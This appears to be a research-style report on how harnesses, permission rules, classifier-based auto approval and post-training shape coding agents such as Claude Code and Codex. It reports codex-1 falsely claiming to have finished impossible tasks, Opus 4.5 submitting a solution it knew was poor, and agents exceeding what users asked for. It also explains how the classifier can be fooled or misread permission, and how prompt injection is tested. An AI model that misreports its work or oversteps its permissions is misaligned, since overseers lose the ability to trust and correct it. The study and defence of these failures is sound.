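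The transcripts show the effect of the harness more clearly than the scores do. At the end of many runs in Codex, GPT-5 wrote a short report and offered to do more if the user wanted, although the test had no user. METR notes that people mostly use Codex and Claude Code interactively and check in on the work. GPT-5 seems to have kept a habit suited to a copilot while running unattended. This test can't establish whether the habit came from Codex's instructions or from GPT-5's training.

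In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan and found only at the last step that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. Claude Code's instructions encourage the model to keep to-do lists to stay on track during long tasks, and METR suggests that the model may have submitted the poor solution rather than untick finished items.

All four are agent harnesses, so METR's results, like those of SWE-Bench Pro V2, are little evidence of what changes when a model moves from a chat panel to an agent. They suggest that once a harness has a working loop and adequate tools, further refinements may add little to the score.

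Microsoft found much larger effects when it compared its new harness with the Standard harness in Copilot Studio. On the same tasks, the new harness raised the pass rate by 10.8 percentage points with an OpenAI model and by 22.1 points with an Anthropic model. Agents using the new harness made nearly twice as many calls to the model, but better caching cut the net cost of processing input by 15 to 21 percent.

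The most likely explanation is how the agents responded to errors. When a tool call failed, agents in the new harness kept trying to solve the problem in 84 to 91 percent of cases, compared with fewer than 7 percent in the Standard harness. Someone who saw only one of these products might call the model persistent or quick to give up, when that behavior depended largely on the harness. Changing the harness seems to matter most when the old one stops the work before it is finished. Lewis's experiment with a small context window fits this pattern, since the control stopped as soon as the conversation no longer fit.

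Microsoft ran these tests itself and published them to promote the new harness, so the exact figures deserve some caution. They also don't fit well with the company's statement that changing the model had little effect on pass rates. If one model gained 11.3 points more than the other, the gap between them must have shifted by that much between harnesses. Their pass rates must therefore have differed by at least 5.6 points in one harness, about half of the smaller harness effect.

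If the configuration claim is correct, a change of settings should have a similar effect on any competent model. In Microsoft's tests, the effect was twice as large for one model as for the other. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in the ReAct harness and GPT-5 in Triframe. Neither result is precise enough to refute the claim, but both suggest that the value of a harness depends partly on the model it runs.

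Public rankings of coding agents rarely help with this question, because they usually compare complete products. GitHub's Copilot Fusion is an extreme case. It is listed in the model picker as if it were a single model, but it is a system that sends each prompt through one or more models. In one of its workflows, a cheap model drafts an answer and a stronger model takes over if the draft fails a quality check. In another, one model writes an answer, a second criticises it and the first revises it. GitHub says that Fusion's highest setting scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, within two points of Claude Code running Opus 5.5, at about half the cost per task. Even if these figures are right, the two products differ in both their models and their harnesses, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the results.

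### When Claude Code got worse

In spring 2026, many users complained that Claude's answers in Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in its products, none of which affected its API. Willison (2026), an independent developer, concluded that the problem was in the harness rather than the models.

In the first change, on March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Its tests had shown only slightly worse results at medium effort. Users said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. Users could have raised the setting themselves, and Anthropic added several notices to remind them, but most kept the default. A vendor's default can therefore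 affect how a product works for most users, even when they can change it with one command.

The second change, which Anthropic introduced on March 26, caused a bug in how the harness managed context. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the record, so that the reasons for each edit stay available to it. The change was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the harness cleared it at every later turn and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the harness discarded even the reasoning behind the current work. As the model continued with less and less record of its reasons, users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

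This bug shows why compaction is risky. The harness still sent the model the actions it had taken but not its reasons for them, and this disrupted long sessions. A chat user who asked only one question would never have encountered the problem.

In the third change, on April 16, Anthropic added instructions limiting the model to at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. When Anthropic later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and used a wider set of tests, one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limits on April 20.

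As evidence, this episode has different strengths from an experiment. The products were real, users noticed the decline before they knew of any cause, and Anthropic says each model's weights stayed the same throughout. But the first two changes overlapped, each of the three affected different users, and Anthropic quantified the harm from only one. Outsiders also have to rely on the company for the diagnosis.

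Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, provides some independent evidence of the symptoms (InfoQ, 2026). She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms it describes largely match those she found.

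Anthropic itself had trouble finding the faults. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's staff were using different builds of Claude Code from the public, that the bug appeared only in sessions left idle, and that the tests were too narrow to detect the 3 percent drop. A researcher comparing copilots with agents could easily miss faults of this size, or mistake one for a difference between the two.

The length limits also show how hard it can be to attribute a behaviour to one part of a product. Anthropic introduced them because Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which helps it on hard problems but uses more tokens. The company addressed this tendency through training, instructions and the way Claude Code displays the model's thinking. A terse reply from Claude Code could therefore result partly from the model's weights and partly from the harness. Anthropic also says it adjusts Claude Code to each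 new model before release. When a new model does better in Claude Code than in another company's harness, part of the advantage may come from the weeks Anthropic spent fitting the two together.

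## Who approves each action

In the agent loop, the harness checks each tool call before running it. The check works like a rule, P, that takes the requested action a and the situation s and returns one of three results:

P(a, s) ∈ {allow, ask, deny}.

"Ask" means that the harness waits for a decision before it runs or refuses the action. The rule has to depend on the situation because the same command can be safe or harmful. For example, it might delete a folder that the agent created a minute ago or one that holds a year of the developer's work.

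Developers can write rules of this kind for Claude Code. The harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. It applies the first rule that matches, even when a later one is more specific. If a developer denies every command for a cloud service, she can't add an exception for the command that only lists files.

Claude Code, rather than the model, enforces these rules, so an instruction in the prompt can change what the model attempts but not what Claude Code permits. When a developer denies a whole tool, Claude Code also removes the tool's description from the context, so the model has no reason to request it. When a developer denies only some uses of a tool, the model may attempt one before a refusal reveals the limit. Because the rules match the text of a command, they can miss the same operation written another way. Anthropic recommends adding a sandbox when a limit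 has to hold.

An "ask" rule needs a person to answer it, but developers can start Claude Code from a script with nobody watching. These runs start in Manual mode, in which most actions need approval, and the harness denies those actions unless the developer has arranged for them to be approved. To let an agent work unattended, the developer therefore has to replace each "ask" with "allow" or "deny" in advance, or have another program answer.

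### The current settings

Claude Code used to start interactive sessions in Manual mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced auto mode as the new default for individual and Team plans. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews risky actions in the user's place. Since version 2.1.283, sessions in a terminal or Visual Studio Code have started in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or her organisation has chosen another mode.

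Codex relies more on its sandbox. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a default preset for projects under version control that lets the agent read files, edit them and run commands inside the project folder. The agent needs the developer's approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. The folder that stores the project's version history is read-only, so the agent can't alter the record of earlier versions without leaving the sandbox.

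When Codex runs in OpenAI's cloud, it has network access while it installs the software the project needs. It then works offline unless the developer has enabled internet access. OpenAI also removes stored passwords and keys before the agent starts, so it can't leak them.

GitHub's background agent works on a single branch without waiting for approval, and a human decides at the end. Before opening the pull request, the agent runs Copilot's code review on its own changes and revises them, as GitHub explained in February. It also scans for insecure code, exposed keys and dependencies with known vulnerabilities. These automated checks may save the developer some work, but she is still the first person to review the result.

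| | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex on the developer's computer, default preset | Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves actions during the work | Classifier, for actions that the rules don't settle | Developer, for actions that leave the sandbox | Nobody |
| Automatic approval | Reads and most edits in the project skip the classifier | Actions inside the sandbox run at once; a reviewer agent can answer other requests | The agent works without approval prompts |
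| Files and network | Sandbox optional; the classifier reviews network commands | Can write only in the project and temporary folders; no network access | Temporary environment, separate from the developer's computer |
| Branches | Can push to most branches of the current project, including the main one | Version history is read-only | One branch |
| Finished work | Developer decides whether to use a pull request | Developer reviews the changes | Developer reviews one pull request |

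Claude Code's auto mode and GitHub's agent differ most in their branch limits. Auto mode lets Claude Code push, or upload, changes directly to a project's main branch, but it blocks pushes that overwrite the branch's history. It also blocks Claude Code from merging pull requests that no human has approved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version that blocked all direct pushes to the main branch. Unless a project has its own rule against direct pushes, a Claude Code user may never see a pull request, whereas GitHub's agent always ends with one.

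### One task with forty actions

Suppose the discount bug leads to a larger clean-up, and the agent makes 40 tool calls. It reads or searches files 18 times, edits project files 10 times, runs the tests 9 times and downloads 3 packages. If nᵢ is the number of actions of type i, and qᵢ is 1 when the permission mode asks about that type and 0 when it doesn't, the number of human decisions is

H = Σ nᵢqᵢ.

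Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists what Claude Code can do without asking in each mode. Manual mode allows only reads without approval, while accept-edits mode also allows file edits. The calculation below adds a policy like Codex's default, under which the agent asks only when an action would leave the sandbox. The counts are illustrative.

| Setting | Reads (18) | Edits (10) | Test runs (9) | Downloads (3) | Human decisions |
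|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual mode | 0 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 22 |
| Accept-edits mode | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Ask only outside the sandbox | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Auto mode, if the classifier blocks nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model and its 40 actions are the same in every row, but changing one setting moves this run from close supervision to almost none. The developer can also reduce the number of decisions in Manual mode from 22 to 14 by choosing "don't ask again" at the first test run, provided every test run uses the same command.

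A real model probably wouldn't make the same 40 calls in every mode. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Changing the mode can therefore change both what the model does and how the harness responds, which complicates any experiment that treats permissions as a separate setting.

### Approval, interruption and review

The calculation includes only approvals given before an action. A person can also interrupt an agent while it works or review the result afterwards, and these forms of supervision prevent different kinds of harm.

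Approving each action beforehand lets the developer stop one that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a database, but it takes the most attention because she has to judge every step separately. Interrupting the agent takes less attention if she is already watching, but it can come too late to stop the step that alarmed her. Review happens once, when she can see the whole change. It works well for code on a separate branch, which she can reject, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

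People seem to think harder about some approvals than others. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3 percent of requests to perform a single action but 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting work. The gap may also arise because plans are worse than single actions or leave more room for disagreement. Even so, reviewing one plan may give a developer more control than deciding on 22 separate steps.

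### How people supervise Claude Code

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured how people supervise agents in Claude Code and on its public API, which other companies use to build agents. It could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but on the API it could examine only separate tool calls, and it sampled 998,481 of them.

Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. The study predates auto mode, and Manual mode was the default at the time, so part of the increase may come from users gradually changing a setting they had never liked.

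Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic suggests that newcomers rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, people who approve fewer actions may still be supervising the agent. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

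The most experienced users may also have preferred automatic approval from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Comparing these heavy users with beginners doesn't show how much any one person changed.

The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The growth described earlier, from under 25 minutes to over 45, was at the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Both explanations are plausible, and they imply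 that a change in who uses the product, or for what, can affect the length of the longest turns without any change in the model.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic also released new models and improved Claude Code during those months, so the figures don't show that less intervention caused the better results.

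Anthropic argues that people give models less autonomy than the models could handle. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 completes half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is the time a person would need and the second is the time the model runs. A fast model might finish five hours of human work in 42 minutes. Many people may also have only small jobs to do.

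#### When Claude stops itself

The model affects its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. Claude did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did, and on complex tasks they were more frequent than interruptions.

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by cause. Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent). It also stopped to collect test results or other diagnostic information (21 percent), clarify a vague request (13 percent), ask for passwords or other access (12 percent) and seek approval (11 percent). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent).

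Some of these stops probably come from Claude's training to pause when a task is ambiguous, described earlier, which doesn't fit easily with the configuration claim. But the harness affects the stops too, since a mode that requires a plan gives Claude another chance to consult the user. The study also can't show whether Claude asked unnecessary questions or went ahead when it should have asked.

#### Agents built by other companies

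Other companies' agents also had less human involvement on harder work. Among the sampled API calls, 87 percent for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent for complex tasks. Overall, 80 percent of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73 percent seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible. Long coding jobs count for more in these percentages because an agent that makes a hundred calls is a hundred times as likely to be sampled as one that makes a single call.

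Claude made most of these classifications, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data. Where they could check, Claude was nearly always correct when it found no human involved, but it sometimes classified a human as involved when none was, so the figures for human involvement are upper limits. Claude may also have missed safeguards outside the text it received, such as a later review by a customer's staff. The study covers one company's models over a few months, and Claude Code was used overwhelmingly for programming.

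### Approval by a classifier

Manual approval is of little use if people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic built auto mode because users were accepting 93 percent of prompts, and the figure had reached 97 percent by August. If approvals were independent, a user who accepts 97 percent of prompts would approve all 22 requests in the earlier example about half the time (0.97²² ≈ 0.51). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. But many users had also turned off some or all of the prompts. By June, 49.5 percent of active users of the terminal version had written a rule approving some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Most of the rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

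Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the alternative as a research preview for Team customers. Reads and most edits inside the project still run immediately, while shell commands, most network requests and actions elsewhere on the computer go to the classifier. In the original design, the classifier's first stage gave a quick yes or no and leaned towards blocking. If it flagged an action, a second stage reasoned about the same information more carefully before deciding.

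The classifier receives the user's messages and the requested actions, but not the working model's explanations or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It removed the results because they could contain prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. A separate check scans that material and warns the working model if anything looks suspicious.

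When the classifier blocks an action, the model can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic's engineering post reports two kinds of error: blocking harmless actions and allowing dangerous ones.

| Test cases | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
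| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 percent of the needless blocks, but it allows dangerous actions more often. The 17 percent figure matters most because those cases came from real work. There were only 52 of them, so the true rate could easily be between about 10 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but treated something the user had said as permission for more than it covered. The default classifier has since changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so current error rates may differ.

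Whether these rates are acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Anthropic calls it a substantial improvement for people who had turned off permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully review every action.

#### Comparing the classifier with people

For its August announcement, Anthropic tested auto mode against people who may not have reviewed so carefully. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a specially built coding environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. They rejected the dangerous command 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more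 prompts.

The human testers rejected only 6 of the commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. A developer responsible for a live database might read the prompts more closely, so the result is best taken as evidence about people who approve commands out of habit.

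Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain some of the gap. A model graded the harm, and the figures don't apply to unflagged sessions.

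Outside companies also ran tests for Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, even in the mode that bypasses permission checks, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average. Nearly all the resistance in this test must therefore have come from the models rather than from auto mode.

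Permissions made a clearer difference for an OpenAI model in the same evaluation. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03 percent of attempts when Codex had full access and in 5.83 percent when it used automatic review. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so changing the product cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds. The automatic reviewer may not account for the whole drop, because full access also removes the sandbox.

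#### Willison's objections

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve one action after another, but notes that it still allowed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results because Anthropic commissioned the evaluation.

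Willison's main objection is that an attack can look like ordinary work. Harmful code could arrive through a routine step in setting up a project, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could recognise it. A classifier judges whether an action seems to fit the user's request, and a routine setup step would seem to fit. He prefers to limit the data and tools that an agent can reach, so that a successful attack has less to exploit.

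Codex comes closer to this approach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an optional feature in which a separate reviewer agent approves or denies requests to cross the sandbox boundary, while the working agent's file and network limits stay the same. Unlike the original Claude Code classifier, Codex's reviewer can usually read tool results. This may help it understand what an action would do, but also exposes it to instructions planted in those results. OpenAI warns that the reviewer can make mistakes, especially under attack. The sandbox won't stop a harmful action that the reviewer approves by mistake, so Willison's concern still applies to requests to cross the boundary.

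Automatic review also complicates comparisons that hold the weights fixed. Switching from Manual mode to auto mode leaves the working model's weights unchanged but adds a second model, whose decisions affect what the agent can do. Two products that run the same working model may therefore differ partly because of another model's training. The configuration claim is consistent with this if "the weights" means only those of the working model.

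### Permissions that adapt

All these systems apply rules that someone wrote in advance. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead propose an agent that adjusts its permissions based on a developer's past decisions. They first surveyed 21 software engineers. Eleven preferred an agent to check in at important milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

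Hedwig is a coding agent that runs in a terminal. It keeps strict rules, such as never editing a certain folder, separate from softer preferences. Its software enforces the strict rules directly and adds the preferences to the model's prompt when they are relevant. For everything else, it uses logistic regression to estimate whether the developer would approve an action:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w·x)).

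Here x is a list of 13 features, such as the size of the change, its risk and the developer's earlier approvals and refusals. The weight of each feature is given by w, and the constant b sets the starting point. In a demonstration, Hedwig silently approved actions scoring above 0.90 and asked about those below 0.20. It carried out those in between and listed them for later inspection. After each of the developer's decisions, Hedwig adjusts w slightly, so repeated approvals of similar changes lead to fewer questions. The weights in w belong to a small statistical model, and the language model's own weights never change.

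Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small programming tasks with 11 file changes, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both. They gave Hedwig an invented history from a cautious or a permissive developer and gave Claude Code written instructions with similar preferences. Another Claude model judged that the cautious developer needed four check-ins. Hedwig made all four plus two unnecessary ones, while Claude Code made two of the four. For the permissive developer, Hedwig made four check-ins, all unnecessary, and Claude Code made none.

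The same model consulted the developer between zero and six times, depending on the product and the developer's preferences. But each condition ran only once, no real developers took part, and the count excluded Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts. The results illustrate what the design can do but don't establish that it works better.

One learned weight is also hard to explain. In a separate exercise with invented decisions, training on a cautious developer's choices raised the weight on risky kinds of change. According to the paper, a higher weight favours automatic approval, which is the opposite of what a cautious developer would want. Either the paper misstates the effect of a higher weight, or training moved the weight in the wrong direction.

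Habitual approval could cause a larger problem, because Hedwig treats an approval rate of at least 90 percent as a sign that a developer wants fewer check-ins. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, so most would probably reach that threshold, including those who never read the prompts. Hedwig also records how carefully a developer reviews changes, which might help distinguish trust from inattention, but only a study with real developers could show whether it does.

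## What post-training changes in the weights

A permission mode determines which of a model's requests the harness carries out, but it can't make the model request the right thing. In the discount example, an agent with permission to run every test still leaves the invoice bug in place if the model stops after the first test passes. Whether the model runs the other tests depends on its instructions and on habits that post-training put into its weights.

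A company that builds both the model and the harness can fix such a problem in either one. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, said on a podcast from the software company LinearB that his team solves some problems by training a new model rather than changing the harness. The two fixes can look identical to a user, but only a fix in the harness would fit the configuration claim.

### Reinforcement learning on coding tasks

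In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For a coding agent, it works roughly as follows:

1. The company sets up a sandbox with a repository (a project's files and their history), a task such as a bug report, and tests or some other way to score the result.
2. The model works on the task through an agent loop. It searches, edits and runs commands until it stops or runs out of time.
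3. The model attempts the same task several times. The attempts differ because the model's text is partly random.
4. A grader scores each attempt, for example by running the tests or by having another model judge the code.
5. Training adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the good attempts, and less likely to write what it wrote in the bad ones.

A standard form of the last step is

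Δw = η · (1/N) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄) ∇ log p_w(τᵢ).

Here τᵢ is everything the model wrote in attempt i, including its tool calls, and p_w(τᵢ) is the probability that the current weights w gave to that text. Rᵢ is the attempt's score, R̄ is the average score of the N attempts, and η sets the step size. The gradient, ∇, is the direction to move the weights to make the attempt more likely. OpenAI's descriptions of its coding models cover the tasks and goals of training but not the algorithm, so its method may differ.

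Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the discount bug, and an attempt scores 1 if both the discount test and the invoice test pass and 0 otherwise. In two attempts, the model runs all the tests, finds the second bug and fixes it. The average score is 0.25, so those two attempts enter the sum with a weight of +0.75 and the other six with −0.25. Running all the tests becomes more likely because the model did it in the attempts that scored well, even though nobody told it to.

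The score applies to the whole attempt, so a pointless step in a successful attempt gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem. Over many tasks this undeserved credit mostly cancels out, because pointless steps also occur in failed attempts.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly a habit can grow. Let p be the chance that the model runs all the tests, and suppose it succeeds 60 percent of the time when it does and 10 percent when it doesn't. If p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), the average update changes θ by

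η · p(1 − p)(0.6 − 0.1).

With η = 10, three updates raise p from 20 percent to 36, 64 and then 85 percent. Real training changes billions of numbers and moves more slowly. The method is also limited by the factor p(1 − p), which is zero if the model never runs all the tests, because training then has nothing to reinforce.

### Habits that could come from training or from the harness

OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes this kind of training for codex-1, the model behind the first version of the Codex agent. (A system card documents a model's tests and safeguards.) OpenAI trained codex-1 on real coding tasks in various environments, aiming for code that resembles human work, follows instructions closely and passes its tests after repeated runs.

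Checking work is therefore partly a trained habit. But OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) shows that the harness also instructed codex-1 to run every check listed in a project's AGENTS.md, a file of directions for agents. A developer who saw Codex run the tests couldn't tell whether it did so because of its training or its instructions.

Reinforcement learning will similarly favour persistence if a second or third try often succeeds after a failed one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) claims that this later model keeps working through large changes even when its plans change or its attempts fail. But a model trained to try again still needs a harness that allows it to, and in Microsoft's comparison of two harnesses, whether the same models continued or gave up after an error depended mostly on the harness.

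Reliable tool calling is easier to attribute to post-training. The harness can supply a tool's description, but the model has to write each call correctly, and during training a malformed call wastes a step or ends the attempt. OpenAI lists more reliable tool calling among GPT-5.2-Codex's improvements.

Post-training can also prepare a model for context compaction, in which the harness replaces old steps with a summary. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025) describes that model as the company's first to be natively trained to work across several context windows. A harness can compact the context for any model, but a model with this training has practised continuing from a summary. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI is trying another arrangement with GPT-6 Astra, in which the agent keeps notes across windows and can search earlier windows. A future model trained on that arrangement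 may do worse in a harness that only provides summaries.

#### Admitting failure

The clearest measurement of a trained habit comes from early tests of codex-1, in which OpenAI gave the agent impossible tasks, such as changing code that didn't exist. The agent often claimed to have finished them. This isn't very surprising, because a reward for finished code alone gives no credit for honestly reporting failure.

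OpenAI responded by building training environments that lacked files the task required or contained the wrong repository. Training penalised results that didn't match the model's actions and rewarded the model for acknowledging uncertainty and missing resources. On artificial tasks of this kind, the share in which the agent correctly reported that it couldn't finish rose from 15 to 85 percent.

This result is hard to reconcile with either the label claim or the configuration claim. A developer who assigns an impossible task to a background agent relies on its final report, and training raised the accuracy of that report by 70 percentage points. But the artificial tasks resembled the training, so the improvement on real projects may have been smaller. The trained model still failed to report the problem in 15 percent of cases.

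### OpenAI's coding models

OpenAI released a series of models specialised for coding before it merged them into its general line.

| Model | Released | Starting point | What OpenAI trained or emphasised |
|---|---|---|---|
| codex-1 | May 2025 | o3, a general reasoning model | Running tests until they pass; admitting failure |
| GPT-5-Codex | September 2025 | GPT-5 | Whole projects, large refactors and code review |
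| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | An updated general reasoning model | Work across several context windows |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Long tasks; leaving the user's own edits alone |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Combines the strengths of GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2 | Long tasks that a person can redirect |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | General reasoning line | General work, with GPT-5.3-Codex's coding abilities |

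At the start of this series, OpenAI used different models for the two kinds of work. Codex-1 ran the cloud agent, which typically took 1 to 30 minutes per task. Users couldn't correct it while it worked. For Codex CLI, which developers used interactively in the terminal, OpenAI trained a smaller model based on o4-mini to answer questions and make edits quickly. OpenAI nevertheless expected that pairing with an AI and delegating to one would converge.

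Codex-1 also shows that post-training can matter without raising a benchmark score. Its results on SWE-bench were similar to o3's, and OpenAI concluded that the extra training hadn't substantially changed what the model could do. But it found that codex-1 produced cleaner patches, ready for a person to review. A test that only checks whether the code works wouldn't measure this difference, which matters a good deal to a developer who first sees the work in a pull request.

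#### GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5

Comparing GPT-5-Codex with GPT-5 comes closer to isolating post-training, because GPT-5-Codex is a version of GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), the company trained GPT-5-Codex on building projects from scratch, adding features and tests, debugging, reviewing code and doing large refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes the training method in nearly the same words as for codex-1.

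The gains were uneven. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5 Codex designed for bug fixes and code generation* gives these scores:

| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5-Codex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 74.5% | 1.7 points |
| OpenAI's refactoring tasks | 33.9% | 51.3% | 17.4 points |

The difference on SWE-bench Verified is eight or nine of its 500 tasks. A score near 73 percent has a standard error of about 2 points, so the result is only weak evidence of an improvement.

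GPT-5-Codex's score also isn't directly comparable with the 74.9 percent that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 at launch, which Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* cites. OpenAI explains that it had tested only 477 of the 500 tasks at that point, because the rest wouldn't run on its systems. Comparing the two scores therefore makes GPT-5-Codex look slightly worse than the model it came from. GPT-5's launch score and its later score on all 500 tasks are consistent if it solved about 7 of the 23 added tasks.

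The refactoring gain is much harder to dismiss. OpenAI drew these tasks from large, established projects, and its example is a change to 3,541 lines in 232 files. The company also trained GPT-5-Codex on large refactors, so the test measures something close to what the training rewarded. The gain shows that post-training can greatly improve an agent on one kind of long task while barely affecting its score on shorter fixes.

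OpenAI calls GPT-5-Codex "equally proficient" at quick interactive sessions and long independent work. In the tenth of its employees' turns that generated the fewest tokens, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7 percent fewer tokens than GPT-5. In the tenth that generated the most, it spent twice as long as GPT-5 reasoning, editing and testing. In trials, it worked for more than seven hours without help. VentureBeat adds that GPT-5-Codex doesn't route requests to different sub-models. The same weights had therefore learned to handle both short exchanges with a waiting developer and long tasks done while the developer is away.

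The token figures don't measure the quality of the quick answers, and employees may have given the two models different work. OpenAI recommended GPT-5-Codex only for agentic coding in Codex or similar environments, so its "interactive sessions" were with an agent that could run tools, unlike a simple chat panel.

The missing evidence is easier to see in the earlier notation. Write w_C for GPT-5-Codex's weights and w₅ for GPT-5's. The effect of the extra training on the gap between agent and copilot is

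G(w_C) − G(w₅) = [y(w_C, agent) − y(w₅, agent)] − [y(w_C, copilot) − y(w₅, copilot)].

On refactoring, the gain in independent work is 17.4 points. Both benchmarks test independent work, so they don't measure the gain in copilot work. If GPT-5-Codex were also about 17 points better at guiding a developer through a refactor in a chat panel, training would have improved both products equally and left the gap between them unchanged. That result would be consistent with the claim that configuration explains the gap. A copilot gain close to zero would count against that claim.

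### The merger with the general model

By the end of 2025, the specialised model was only slightly ahead of the general one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) and its later announcement of GPT-5.4 include scores for four models on several of the same tests. SWE-Bench Pro contains software problems in four programming languages, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 contains jobs such as compiling code and setting up servers. GDPval counts how often a model's work beats or ties that of professionals in 44 occupations.

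| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 55.6% | 56.4% | 56.8% | 57.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 62.2% | 64.0% | 77.3% | 75.1% |
| GDPval | 70.9% | – | 70.9% | 83.0% |

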